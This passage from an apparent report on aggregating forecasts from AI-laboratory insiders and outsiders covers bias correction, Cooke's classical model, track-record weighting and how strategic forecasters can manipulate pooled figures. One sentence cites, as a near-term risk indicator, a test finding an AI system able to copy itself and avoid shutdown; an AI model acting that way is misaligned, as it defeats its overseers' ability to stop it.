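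Outsiders may also know things that insiders do not, such as how well hospitals defend their computer networks. In that case, no average of the two groups' forecasts can use all the available information. Suppose everyone starts from a probability of 12 percent, or log-odds of −2. Public evidence adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the insiders' private evidence independently adds 1, and the outsiders' private evidence independently adds 0.5. Insiders would then say 38 percent and outsiders 27 percent. An equal average of the two is 32 percent, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would say 50 percent, which is higher than either group's forecast.

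Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, explains why this happens. The average counts the shared evidence in full, because both forecasts include it, but counts each private piece only in part. The organiser cannot fix this by adding the two shifts, since that would count the shared evidence twice. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how much of a shift came from which evidence. Averages work well when nearly all the information is shared, as at an English country fair in 1906, where 787 people looked at the same ox and their mean guess was within a pound of its weight.

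In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world events, moving the average forecast away from 50 percent made it more accurate. In the example, that correction would be a mistake because it would lower the 32 percent forecast, even though the evidence had raised it from 12. In Satopää's theory, the correction should move the forecast away from the figure people would have given without specific evidence. The theory also assumes that forecasts are unbiased. If the insiders' figure is high because of self-interest, this correction increases their bias.

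Asking forecasters a second question can reveal more about their evidence. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking each respondent for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. People who rely on widely shared information will expect others to agree with them, while people with private information may expect a gap. A method called pivoting uses these answers to separate shared from private information and recombine them. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, develops a stronger version for cases without historical data, which makes the approach attractive for long-range AI questions. But pivoting addresses errors that come from shared information. If insiders overstate a probability and expect their colleagues to do the same, their two answers will agree and the method is unlikely to reveal the bias.

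Even without bias, it matters whether the organiser knows who is better informed. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) studied an organiser who sees two unbiased forecasts and knows that one forecaster has all the other's information and more, but doesn't know which one. They measured how much worse the pool's expected Brier score could be than that of someone with all the information. An equal-weighted average does worst when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50 percent, while the other knows the answer and says 0 or 100. The average is then off by 25 percentage points, so its Brier score is 0.0625 worse.

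The best rule found has a loss of at most about 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee less. Always trusting the more extreme forecast has a worst-case loss of at least 0.071, which is worse than weighting the forecasts equally. An organiser who knew that the insiders were unbiased and better informed could adopt their forecast.

### How medical researchers combine biased studies

Medical researchers face a similar choice when some of the treatment studies they want to combine are poorly designed. They can discard the studies that fall below a minimum standard, or keep them and account for their bias.

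*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) compared these approaches using a British appraisal of anti-D, an injection that prevents pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. The appraisers had found eleven studies, most of them weak, and relied mainly on the two they considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues kept eight. Four assessors estimated how large an effect each source of bias might have produced in each study if the injection did nothing.

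The assessors estimated each study's bias as a range. The method subtracts the middle of that range from the study's result and adds the uncertainty about the bias to the study's variance. A study can therefore keep most of its weight if its bias is large but well understood, but it loses much of that weight if the bias is very uncertain. For insiders, the two adjustments correspond to the mean and variance of their shared bias.

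In the two preferred studies, the odds of producing antibodies with the injection were 0.37 times the odds without it. The eight studies gave a ratio of 0.28 before correction and 0.25 after correction for all the biases. Correction widened the 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56 and almost tripled the variance. All three analyses favoured the injection, so the case does not show which approach is more accurate, but it shows that researchers can use biased evidence without claiming more certainty than it supports.

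Some researchers use fixed discounts instead. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that assigns a quality weight of 1 to randomised trials, 0.5 to studies based on patient registries and 0.2 to case series. Giving an insider's forecast half the weight of an outsider's would be a similar rule. Turner and colleagues object to weighting by quality scores, partly because a score doesn't reflect the direction of a bias. A fixed discount on insiders has the same weakness, since it treats a group whose forecasts are always too high the same as one whose forecasts are too high and too low equally often.

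Turner and colleagues also advise assessors not to judge a study's bias by the size of its result. For a pool of AI forecasts, this means deciding how much to correct or down-weight insiders before seeing their forecasts. Otherwise the organiser may treat a high forecast as evidence of bias and discount it for that reason alone.

The method in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* treats medical trials at low risk of bias as unbiased and assumes that the others estimate the same effect with a bias added. We can't confidently treat outsiders' AI forecasts as unbiased in the same way, because most outsiders have recently underestimated progress in AI. A gap between their forecasts and those of insiders could therefore be due to the outsiders' error.

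### What is missing for AI laboratories

An organiser can measure the formula's denominator, A + B − 2C, without waiting for any outcomes, because it equals the average squared gap between the two groups' forecasts over many questions. If insiders know everything outsiders know, it also equals P + D, where P is the value of the insiders' private information and D is the damage from their bias and noise. But the organiser cannot tell from the gap alone how much of the total is P and how much is D. With an average squared gap of 0.75, insiders deserve 80 percent of the weight if P is 0.6 and D is 0.15, but 20 percent if those values are swapped.

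The main surveys do not supply the other quantities:

- **Mean bias:** The published track records do not show results for ordinary laboratory staff separately.
- **Variation in the shared bias:** Measuring this would require the same insiders to answer many questions that then resolve. Even in medicine, Turner and colleagues found that studies of bias reported its average size but not how much it varied.
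- **Individual noise:** Anthropic's staff survey did not record probabilities, so it cannot show how widely they differ.
- **Errors in common with outsiders:** Estimating C would require both groups to answer the same questions at the same time.

For harm and long-run catastrophe, there are hardly any outcomes from which to calculate any of these.

Organisers could estimate the missing numbers from past forecasts, but the formula gives the best share only if those estimates are good. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues write in *The forecast combination puzzle* that estimated weights often perform poorly in practice. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat even in economics, where data are plentiful. In one exception, Radchenko and colleagues improved on equal weights by more than 20 percent for unemployment forecasts in a European Central Bank survey by choosing how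 far to let weights fall below zero.

The example shows why equal weights do so well. With a mean bias of 0.5, an equal split is only 8 percentage points from the insiders' best share and raises the pool's error by 0.006. In general, the error added by choosing the wrong share is A + B − 2C times the square of that share's distance from the best one, so it is small when the groups usually agree and large when they are far apart.

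The gap also limits how much weight insiders can deserve. If the groups don't tend to err in opposite directions, C is zero or positive, and the insiders' best share is at most B divided by the average squared gap. In the ten-person example at the beginning, the outsiders' log-odds average is 21 percent and the insiders' is 66 percent, so the squared gap in log-odds is about 3.9. If that gap is typical and B, the outsiders' mean squared error, is 0.41, the insiders should get at most about 10 percent of the weight, and the pooled forecast would be no higher than 25 percent.

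For the pooled forecast to reach the agency's trigger of 33 percent, insiders would need at least 31 percent of the weight. That share could be best only if the outsiders' mean squared error were at least 1.2, a typical error of about 1.1 in log-odds. With an error of that size, outsiders would say 21 percent when the correct figure was about 45 percent. The agency can therefore start by checking how wrong outsiders usually are, which is easier than checking the insiders' motives. The calculation also assumes that insiders do not change their answers once they know how the organiser will weight them.

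## Can track records set the weights?

The best weight for insiders depends on how wrong each group usually is, which the organiser can estimate from resolved questions. With track-record weighting, the organiser also doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, because insiders who forecast badly lose influence whatever the reason. Engineers and scientists have set weights this way for decades, on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, and the results usually beat equal weights. But measuring skill takes many resolved questions, and AI forecasting has few, with none on catastrophe.

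### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It tests experts on calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the steps:

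1. For each question, the expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.
2. The organiser counts how often the truth fell into each of the four ranges that these numbers create. A perfectly calibrated expert should see 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the answers there in the long run.
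3. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would see counts at least this far from the expected ones by bad luck. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the organiser calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p) and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible values.
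5. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, but it is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The organiser tries several cut-offs, scores each resulting pool as if it were an expert, and keeps the best.

The table applies this to three invented experts who answer ten questions about AI progress. The information scores and the 0.05 cut-off are also invented.

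| Expert | Truth below low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Truth above high value | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 77% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 23% |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0% |

Expert C regularly expects more progress than happens, so the model excludes C without using any information about C's employer. An expert whose forecasts were too low by the same amount would have the same counts in reverse order and the same score, so the model would exclude them too. Because the score doesn't depend on the direction of the error, the model discards a biased expert's knowledge when it could have corrected the bias.

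Excluding experts by score can remove most of them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores that would fail a statistical test at the 5 percent level. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the model gave one of them 98 percent of the weight. An organiser who adopted the model to deal with insiders might remove most of the outsiders as well.

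### Does it beat equal weights?

The model's pool scored higher than an equally weighted one in 44 of the 45 studies conducted by 2006. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The comparison used the same scoring formula and the same questions that had been used to set the weights.

A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the pool on others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports such a test on 33 later studies. It set the weights on 80 percent of each study's calibration questions, scored the pool on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted pool beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions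 were used to set the weights and score the pool. In the worst study, its score was less than half that of equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted pool did better in 42. Its advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights had a better average calibration score on new questions, 0.54 compared with 0.43. An agency that mainly wants to avoid false confidence might therefore prefer equal weights.

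Earlier tests gave less consistent results. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the model does on new questions. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The model came out ahead in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses, and only one found a significant advantage.

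Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is unfair to the model, because it can shift weight away from the experts who best predicted the answer on which the pool is then tested. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the record contains equal numbers of heads and tails. If weights depend on how well each expert's forecast fits the record, the two experts get equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50 percent. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled probability of the missing tail falls to 32 percent.

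Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the larger validation studies, so he has an interest in the result. But the data are public, and the study by Cooke and colleagues includes a test that does not depend on his weights. They randomly shuffled the experts' answers within each panel, a thousand times per study. If experts' scores differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. So experts in most of these panels differed in skill, although the researchers estimate that the differences may have been noise in about a fifth of them.

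The gain for a single best estimate was smaller. Averaging the experts' medians, the usual practice, produced errors 65 percent larger than the model's, but combining their full probability distributions with equal weights produced errors only about 13 percent larger. An organiser who asks forecasters for ranges as well as best guesses can get most of the benefit without scoring anyone.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them got no weight with some sets and all of it with others. If that happened in an AI pool, leaving out a different three questions could change the published forecast from an insider's to an outsider's.

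*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared equal weights and scoring with a third option, a discussion procedure in which experts declare any vested interests, give their own estimates and then agree on one distribution. The discussion procedure did best in the paper's single medical example.

### What would the pool lose without one person?

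The classical model scores each expert separately, whereas contribution weighting measures each person's effect on the pool. Budescu and Chen (2015) proposed this method in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. The organiser calculates the pool's score on past questions with and without each person, then takes the average difference. People who improve the pool get weight in proportion to their contribution, and the rest get none. Budescu and Chen found that this beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy in forecasts of current events.

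Insiders can be less accurate than outsiders and still improve the pool. Suppose three outsiders say 30 percent on each of two questions, and an insider says 90 percent on the first and 80 percent on the second. The first event happens and the second does not. The insider's average Brier score is 0.325, worse than each outsider's 0.29. The average of all four forecasts scores 0.242, so removing the insider would worsen the pool's score by 0.048.

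In the same example, removing any one outsider improves the pool's score slightly, because the other two give the same forecast. A rule that dropped everyone with a negative contribution would drop all three outsiders and leave only the insider, whose score is worse than the original pool's. The organiser can avoid this by measuring each group's contribution instead. Removing all the outsiders would worsen the pool's score by 0.083, so the outsiders as a group, like the insider, have a positive contribution. Weighting the groups in proportion to their contributions gives the outsiders 63 percent and the insider 37 percent, and improves the pool's score to 0.232.

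Even an unlimited track record may not reveal the best way to combine forecasts. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, imagine an event with a 50 percent chance and three independent clues, each of which is right three times out of four. One expert sees the first two clues and the other sees the last two. If only the middle clue points to yes, both experts say 50 percent, although the three clues together imply 25 percent. If only the middle clue points to no, both experts still say 50 percent, but the three clues imply 75 percent. The organiser sees the same two forecasts in both cases and cannot tell the cases apart, however many past forecasts have been scored. The problem arises even though the experts are assumed to be honest.

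### Stock analysts differ more in bias than in skill

Stock analysts predict company earnings every quarter, and the companies then publish the actual figures. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018) used these records to compare the value of weighting by skill with the value of correcting bias. It covered forecasts for large American companies from 2010 to 2016, including about 434,000 forecasts by 5,711 analysts for S&P 500 companies.

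For each analyst and company, they averaged the analyst's past errors and subtracted that average from the next forecast. They then predicted the size of each analyst's remaining error from past accuracy and other information, such as the age of the forecast. Analysts whose predicted error was larger than average got zero weight. The table shows how much each step reduced the error of a simple average of the forecasts, taking the median over all earnings reports.

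| Method | S&P 500 companies | NASDAQ-100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by skill only | 3% | 5% |
| Correcting individual bias only | 15% | 22% |
| Both | 21% | 28% |

Ban and Mansour conclude that analysts differ only modestly in skill but have large individual biases. An organiser of AI forecasts might therefore gain more from measuring how much each person tends to forecast too high or too low than from ranking people by accuracy.

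Each analyst's bias also varied by company, so correcting it separately for each company worked better than using one correction per analyst or one for everybody. If AI forecasters' biases vary in a similar way, a correction learned from an insider's forecasts of benchmark scores may not suit that person's forecasts about a rival company, and is even less likely to suit their forecasts of harm.

Ban and Mansour also tried tracking the analysts' employers instead of the analysts. The improvement fell from 20.9 to 19.8 percent for the S&P 500 and from 27.7 to 27.6 percent for the NASDAQ-100. They read this as evidence that bias is mainly individual. But tracking employers worked nearly as well, perhaps because a brokerage often has only one analyst covering a given company. The result doesn't settle whether a laboratory's staff share a bias.

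Analysts are a favourable case for this method. Ban and Mansour had at least six years of earlier forecasts to learn from, and every company reported a new result each quarter. Nobody has published a comparable archive of forecasts by AI laboratory employees.

### How many questions would it take for AI?

Suppose two forecasters' long-run Brier scores differ by 0.02, for example 0.18 and 0.20. On any single question, the gap between their scores varies widely around that average, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.15/√n. For a gap of 0.02 to reach the usual 5 percent threshold of statistical significance, it must be 1.96 standard errors, so

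n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216.

With 216 questions, the organiser would still miss the difference about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to be below 0.02 as above it. The organiser would need about 441 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of detection | Questions for an 80% chance |
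|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 864 | 1,764 |
| 0.02 | 216 | 441 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 18 |

A short record can therefore identify a very poor forecaster but cannot rank good ones. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 38 resolved questions across all subjects after about three years. At that rate, resolving 216 would take 17 years. The classical model can require even more. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, although most studies use about ten questions.

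Picking the best of several people makes luck a bigger problem. If ten equally skilled forecasters each answer 40 questions with this much noise, the top scorer will on average appear 0.026 better than the group, which is more than the real difference in the example.

A short track record can justify a small adjustment to the weights, even before the differences between forecasters are statistically significant. Suppose forecasters' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. The best estimate of the gap between one forecaster's true average score and the group's is then about a quarter of the observed gap after 10 questions, 60 percent after 40, and almost 90 percent after 216. The weights would start nearly equal and move apart as evidence accumulated.

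A bias common to all insiders is easier to detect. If their forecasts average 29 percent for events that happen 20 percent of the time, about 75 independent questions would be enough to detect it at the same significance threshold.

All these numbers are for independent questions, but many questions about AI depend on the same improvements in models. Calleo examined three studies whose questions repeated similar measurements across regions and periods. In his main analysis, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He also shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for what the expert knows, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones for the calibration score.

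Good forecasters can also score badly when the outcomes they predict share a cause. In Calleo's simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. An unexpected burst of AI progress could likewise give a careful outsider a bad score. Correcting for shared causes would make the scores more accurate, but Calleo found that the correction did not by itself improve the forecasts.

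### Questions that insiders know about or control

The classical model requires questions whose answers the experts do not know. A question about when a laboratory will release its next model does not meet this requirement if an employee has seen the schedule. The problem is worse if the employee helps to set the schedule, because they can make their own forecast come true.

Questions about an insider's own company can inflate the insider's weight on everything else. Suppose an insider and an outsider each answer 100 questions, of which 20 concern the insider's company. The insider's average Brier score on those 20 is 0.02, and the outsider's is 0.20. On the other 80, both average 0.20. The insider's overall score is then 0.164, and weighting in inverse proportion to the overall score would give the insider 22 percent more weight than the outsider, even on subjects where they are equally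 good.

The organiser could leave out any question whose outcome a participant can control, and score the rest separately by subject. An employee who reliably predicts their company's test results would then get extra weight on its next test result, but not on other subjects.

A good record also does not prove that a forecaster will be honest when the stakes change. An insider might forecast a hundred harmless benchmark questions sincerely and then face one that could trigger regulation. Suppose they believe the probability is 50 percent but report 20 percent. Their expected score worsens by 0.09 on that question, but their average over all 101 worsens by less than 0.001. No organiser could notice the change, and the insider's good record would give the misleading answer more influence than a newcomer's answer.

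### When the question never resolves

Colson and Cooke acknowledge that organisers can rarely check the forecasts they need, because they ask experts when observations are lacking. Their tests show that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others in the same field. It is a much larger assumption that skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores carries over to forecasting human extinction.

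Waiting for outcomes would not help much even if catastrophes were survivable and frequent. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If 3 percent were correct, the difference in Brier scores would reach significance only after about 650 independent questions of the same kind. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, about 375 would still be needed.

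One substitute is to score people on near-term indicators, which are events that should happen within a few years if the danger is real, such as an independent test finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Forecasters give a probability for each event, and the organiser weights their long-run forecasts by how accurate those probabilities were.

This tests only part of a catastrophe forecast. Two people can agree on the chance that an AI system will pass such a test but disagree on how likely disaster would be if it did, and the indicator's outcome can be used to score only the first estimate. In the tournament, near-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to forecasts of long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the pooled figure very little.

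Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other capable forecasters will say. The tournament used it for dates after 2030. The organiser might score each insider by the squared difference between their answer and the outsiders' median, and each outsider by the squared difference from the insiders' median. The idea is that if nobody can coordinate, the best guess about what other careful people will conclude is whatever the evidence supports. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock reported that people rewarded this way forecast ordinary questions about as accurately as people rewarded for being right.

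That result comes from questions whose outcomes are known, and nobody can repeat the check for extinction. Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that both groups share, because each would correctly predict the other's mistake. It can also reward knowledge of other people's opinions more than knowledge of the danger.

Reciprocal scoring can also give insiders a reason to withhold what they know. Suppose an employee has seen test results that justify a forecast of 60 percent, but expects outsiders, who have not seen them, to say 20 percent. The employee would score best by answering 20 percent, and the pool would lose the private information that was the main reason for including insiders.

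## What if insiders adjust their forecasts to the rule?

The best weight for insiders depends on how they answer. So far their answers have not changed with the weight, but an insider who knows the pooling rule can choose a forecast to produce the published figure they want. Insiders can offset a low weight by exaggerating if the rule averages log-odds, but not if it takes a median. No pooling rule prevents them from influencing what outsiders believe.

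### A lower weight invites a more extreme answer

Suppose outsiders give an event a 20 percent chance, while insiders believe the chance is 35 percent and want the published figure to match. Their reasons may be honest, perhaps because they think the organiser underrates their evidence. The pool averages log-odds, and the insiders know their share of the weight.

Moving the pooled forecast from 20 to 35 percent adds 0.77 to its log-odds. If the insiders' share is w, their answer has to be 0.77/w above the outsiders' log-odds of −1.39. With a share of 0.4, their answer has to be 1.92 higher, at +0.53, which is 63 percent. This exaggeration raises their expected Brier score by the squared gap between what they say and what they believe, shown in the last column of the table.

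| Insiders' share | Pooled figure if they honestly say 35% | Answer needed to make the pool show 35% | Added to expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25.4% | 63% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | 92% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 21.3% | 99.8% | 0.42 |

Cutting insiders' weight therefore reduces the influence of those who answer honestly but not of those willing to exaggerate. If the organiser notices the exaggeration and lowers the weight again, insiders have a reason to exaggerate more.

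One remedy is to cap extreme answers, for example by counting anything above 90 percent as 90 and anything below 10 percent as 10. Insiders with a share of 0.1 could then raise the pool to 26 percent at most, and insiders with a share of 0.2 could raise it to 34 percent. The mean already limits extreme answers because nobody can answer more than 100 percent, so insiders with a share of 0.1 could raise it only to 28 percent. But a cap also discards honest evidence, because an insider whose test results justified a forecast of 1 percent would be counted as forecasting 10 percent.

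The other remedy is to penalise error. In the table, halving the share from 0.4 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the penalty for the full exaggeration. An insider who would accept a penalty of 0.2 to get the figure they want would exaggerate fully at the higher share but not at the lower one. Penalties don't help with forecasts of human extinction. For other forecasts, they work only if the question resolves and the insider cares about the score on that particular question, because one bad answer hardly changes a long record.

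### How far can insiders move a median?

In the ten-person example, the six outsiders said 10, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the median of all ten forecasts was 35 percent. If all four insiders said 100 percent, the median would still be 35. If they all said zero, it would be 12.5, so the insiders can only move the median between 12.5 and 35 percent.

Lowering the insiders' weight narrows the range, and they can't widen it again by exaggerating.

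| Weight of each insider (an outsider counts as 1) | Median if all insiders say 0% | Median if all insiders say 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 1/2 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 20% |

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a rule that treats everyone alike leaves people no reason to exaggerate only if it takes the median of their answers together with some fixed values chosen in advance, known as phantom voters. He assumed that each person has a preferred result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction.

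For ten forecasters, the organiser could add nine phantom forecasts at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 percent. The median of the 19 numbers is 40 percent, close to the mean of the honest forecasts, which is 39.5 percent. The insiders can move the median only between 20 and 40 percent, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate under this version either.

When the number of forecasters is even, the median is usually calculated by averaging the middle two answers, which creates a small incentive to misreport. The outsider who said 30 percent could say 20 instead, which would lower the median from 35 to exactly 30. The organiser can remove this incentive by always publishing the lower of the middle two answers, or always the higher. The organiser should choose which before seeing any forecasts, because in the example the two answers, 30 and 40 percent, fall on opposite sides of the agency's 33 percent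 trigger.

Moulin's result has a more serious limitation. A median gives insiders no reason to overshoot the figure they want published, but they may want a figure they know to be wrong. If the insider who believes 50 percent wants to spare their company the extra safeguards, they could say 35 percent and bring the median down to 32.5, just below the trigger. Nobody would find that answer odd. The same answer would lower the mean only to 38, so an agency using the mean would still act.

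*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's approach to forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a volcanic eruption. The paper focuses on distant or catastrophic events, for which nobody can pay experts according to the outcome. For AI, each forecaster could state the probabilities that damage will stay below $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and the organiser would take the median at each level. No forecaster could then pull the pooled probability closer to their true estimate by misreporting that estimate, whichever level a regulator later chose as its threshold. The paper also shows that a weighted average lacks this property unless one expert has all the weight.

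Their method can hide minority opinions. If two of three experts are certain that damage will be small and the third is certain it will be large, the median gives large damage a probability of zero. A version with evenly spaced phantoms would give it one third.

### Does trimming the extremes help?

A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Many people believe that this protects against manipulation, according to *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019). Figure skating competitions have dropped the highest and lowest scores, and the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR dropped the top and bottom quarters of submissions.

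The next table applies trimming to the ten forecasts, with every forecaster counting equally.

| Answers dropped at each end | Honest result | All insiders say 0% | All insiders say 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 39.5% | 13.5% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 10.8% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 35% | 11.3% | 47.5% |
| 4 (median) | 35% | 12.5% | 35% |

Dropping one answer at each end does almost nothing against four insiders acting together, since three of their answers remain. The organiser has to drop at least as many answers at each end as there are bad reports, which guarantees that the result lies within the range of the honest answers. A trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the answers at each end can therefore tolerate up to a tenth of the reports being bad, and a median can tolerate any share below half. A single bad report can move an uncapped log-odds average anywhere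 if it is close enough to 0 or 100 percent.

Trimming does not make people honest either. Louis and colleagues analysed groups whose members know one another's preferences and can coordinate. They found that under any trimmed mean other than the median, everyone except possibly one person should give the most extreme answer available.

Suppose all ten forecasters, outsiders included, want the published figure to match their own belief. Under the plain mean, the four insiders would say 100 percent and the six outsiders would say zero, giving 40 percent. The five outsiders who want a lower figure can't lower their answers further, the insiders can't raise theirs, and the sixth outsider has the figure they want. The pooled figure is again close to the honest mean, but the individual answers are useless for scoring forecasters or comparing insiders with outsiders. Dropping one answer at each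 end would leave the result at 40 percent, and nine of the ten would still answer 0 or 100.

Louis and colleagues then tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of five chose a number using the mean, a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest answers, or the median. People misreported about as much under the trimmed mean as under the mean, and less under the median, though those with extreme preferences gave somewhat more honest answers as trimming increased.

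A second experiment suggests that people do not always answer truthfully, even under a median rule. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under the mean, people gave extreme answers when the best strategy was easy to see. Under a version of the median adjusted to fit the budget, more people answered truthfully, but those whose answers could not affect the result often did not. An insider whose forecast is far from the middle of a pool is in the same position, so the organiser can trust the median more than the individual forecasts.

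### What can a biased adviser credibly say?

An organiser who knows that insiders exaggerate by 10 points could subtract 10, but the insiders could respond by adding 20. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how this contest ends under cheap talk, where an adviser's statements carry no direct penalty and nobody can verify them. Precise numbers lose their meaning, and the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

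Suppose the organiser thinks the probability supported by the insiders' evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The organiser wants to publish that probability, while the insiders want the published figure to be 10 points higher. The insiders can then credibly send at most two messages. "Low" means below 30 percent, and the organiser publishes the midpoint, 15 percent. "High" means 30 percent or above, and the organiser publishes 65 percent.

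An insider whose evidence supports 25 percent would like the organiser to publish 35. The figure for "low" is 20 points below that and the figure for "high" is 30 points above it, so the insider truthfully says "low". The boundary is at 30 percent because an insider with that estimate would want 40, which is 25 points from both figures. The "high" range is wider because insiders are biased upwards, so the organiser learns less from "high" than from "low".

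The message is coarse, but it reduces the organiser's typical error from 29 points to 18. If the insiders wanted only 5 extra points, they could credibly report one of three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47 percent, and the typical error would be 13 points. If they wanted 25 extra points or more, they could say nothing credible.

When insiders have a strong interest in the result, the organiser may lose little by asking them only whether a probability is above or below a stated level. But the right level depends on the size and direction of their bias, and organisers rarely know either.

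Outsiders' forecasts give the organiser information of its own. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that such information can make an adviser's message less informative. One likely reason is that exaggerating is less risky for an insider when the outsiders' figures limit how far the published forecast overshoots.

Insiders can convey more information when others can check their statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold facts but not falsify them, and places real situations between the two. A penalty for inaccurate forecasts is one way to discourage lying. Test results come closer to verifiable disclosure if an independent evaluator can repeat the test.

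Withholding results can also reveal something about them. If everyone knows that a laboratory has run a particular safety test, the organiser can treat silence as a sign of a poor result, because the laboratory would have a reason to publish a good one. This inference fails if outsiders don't know whether the laboratory ran the test, so the organiser could ask insiders which tests their laboratory has run, as well as what probability they would give.

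### Can rival laboratories keep each other honest?

Two biased advisers can reveal more than one if each has a reason to expose the other's exaggeration. *Strategic Communication Games* considers two advisers who know the same facts and speak in turn. On a single question, such as how capable a model is, the listener can sometimes learn the whole truth by believing the second adviser's contradiction of the first only when it would not benefit the second. This method fails with two questions at once, and a more elaborate version works only if the advisers have opposing biases.

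AI laboratories have opposing interests on some questions and shared interests on others. Suppose the question is whether Anthropic's next model will outperform OpenAI's. Staff at each company would like the forecast to favour their own model and have a reason to challenge the other's claims. If OpenAI staff concede that Anthropic is ahead, the organiser should take that seriously.

Staff at both companies may want a low forecast on a question that could trigger regulation of the whole industry. Suppose the evidence supports a 15 percent chance of serious harm, and both groups say 5 percent. Neither gains by correcting the other, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Adding staff from a third company wouldn't help if that company also wants to avoid regulation. Staff at a company that expected regulation to burden its rivals more than itself might provide a useful check, because their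 interests would differ.

Rival laboratories can check each other's claims about shared knowledge, such as how well a common training method works, but they can't contradict false statements about each other's unreleased models. Competition is therefore least useful for checking the private information that makes insiders valuable.

### When some forecasters want the pool to be wrong

The insiders in these examples want a particular figure. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, make the harsher assumption that some forecasters want the pool to be as wrong as possible, and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. These adversaries know the true outcome, see everyone else's answers and coordinate. The organiser knows roughly how many adversaries there are but not who they are.

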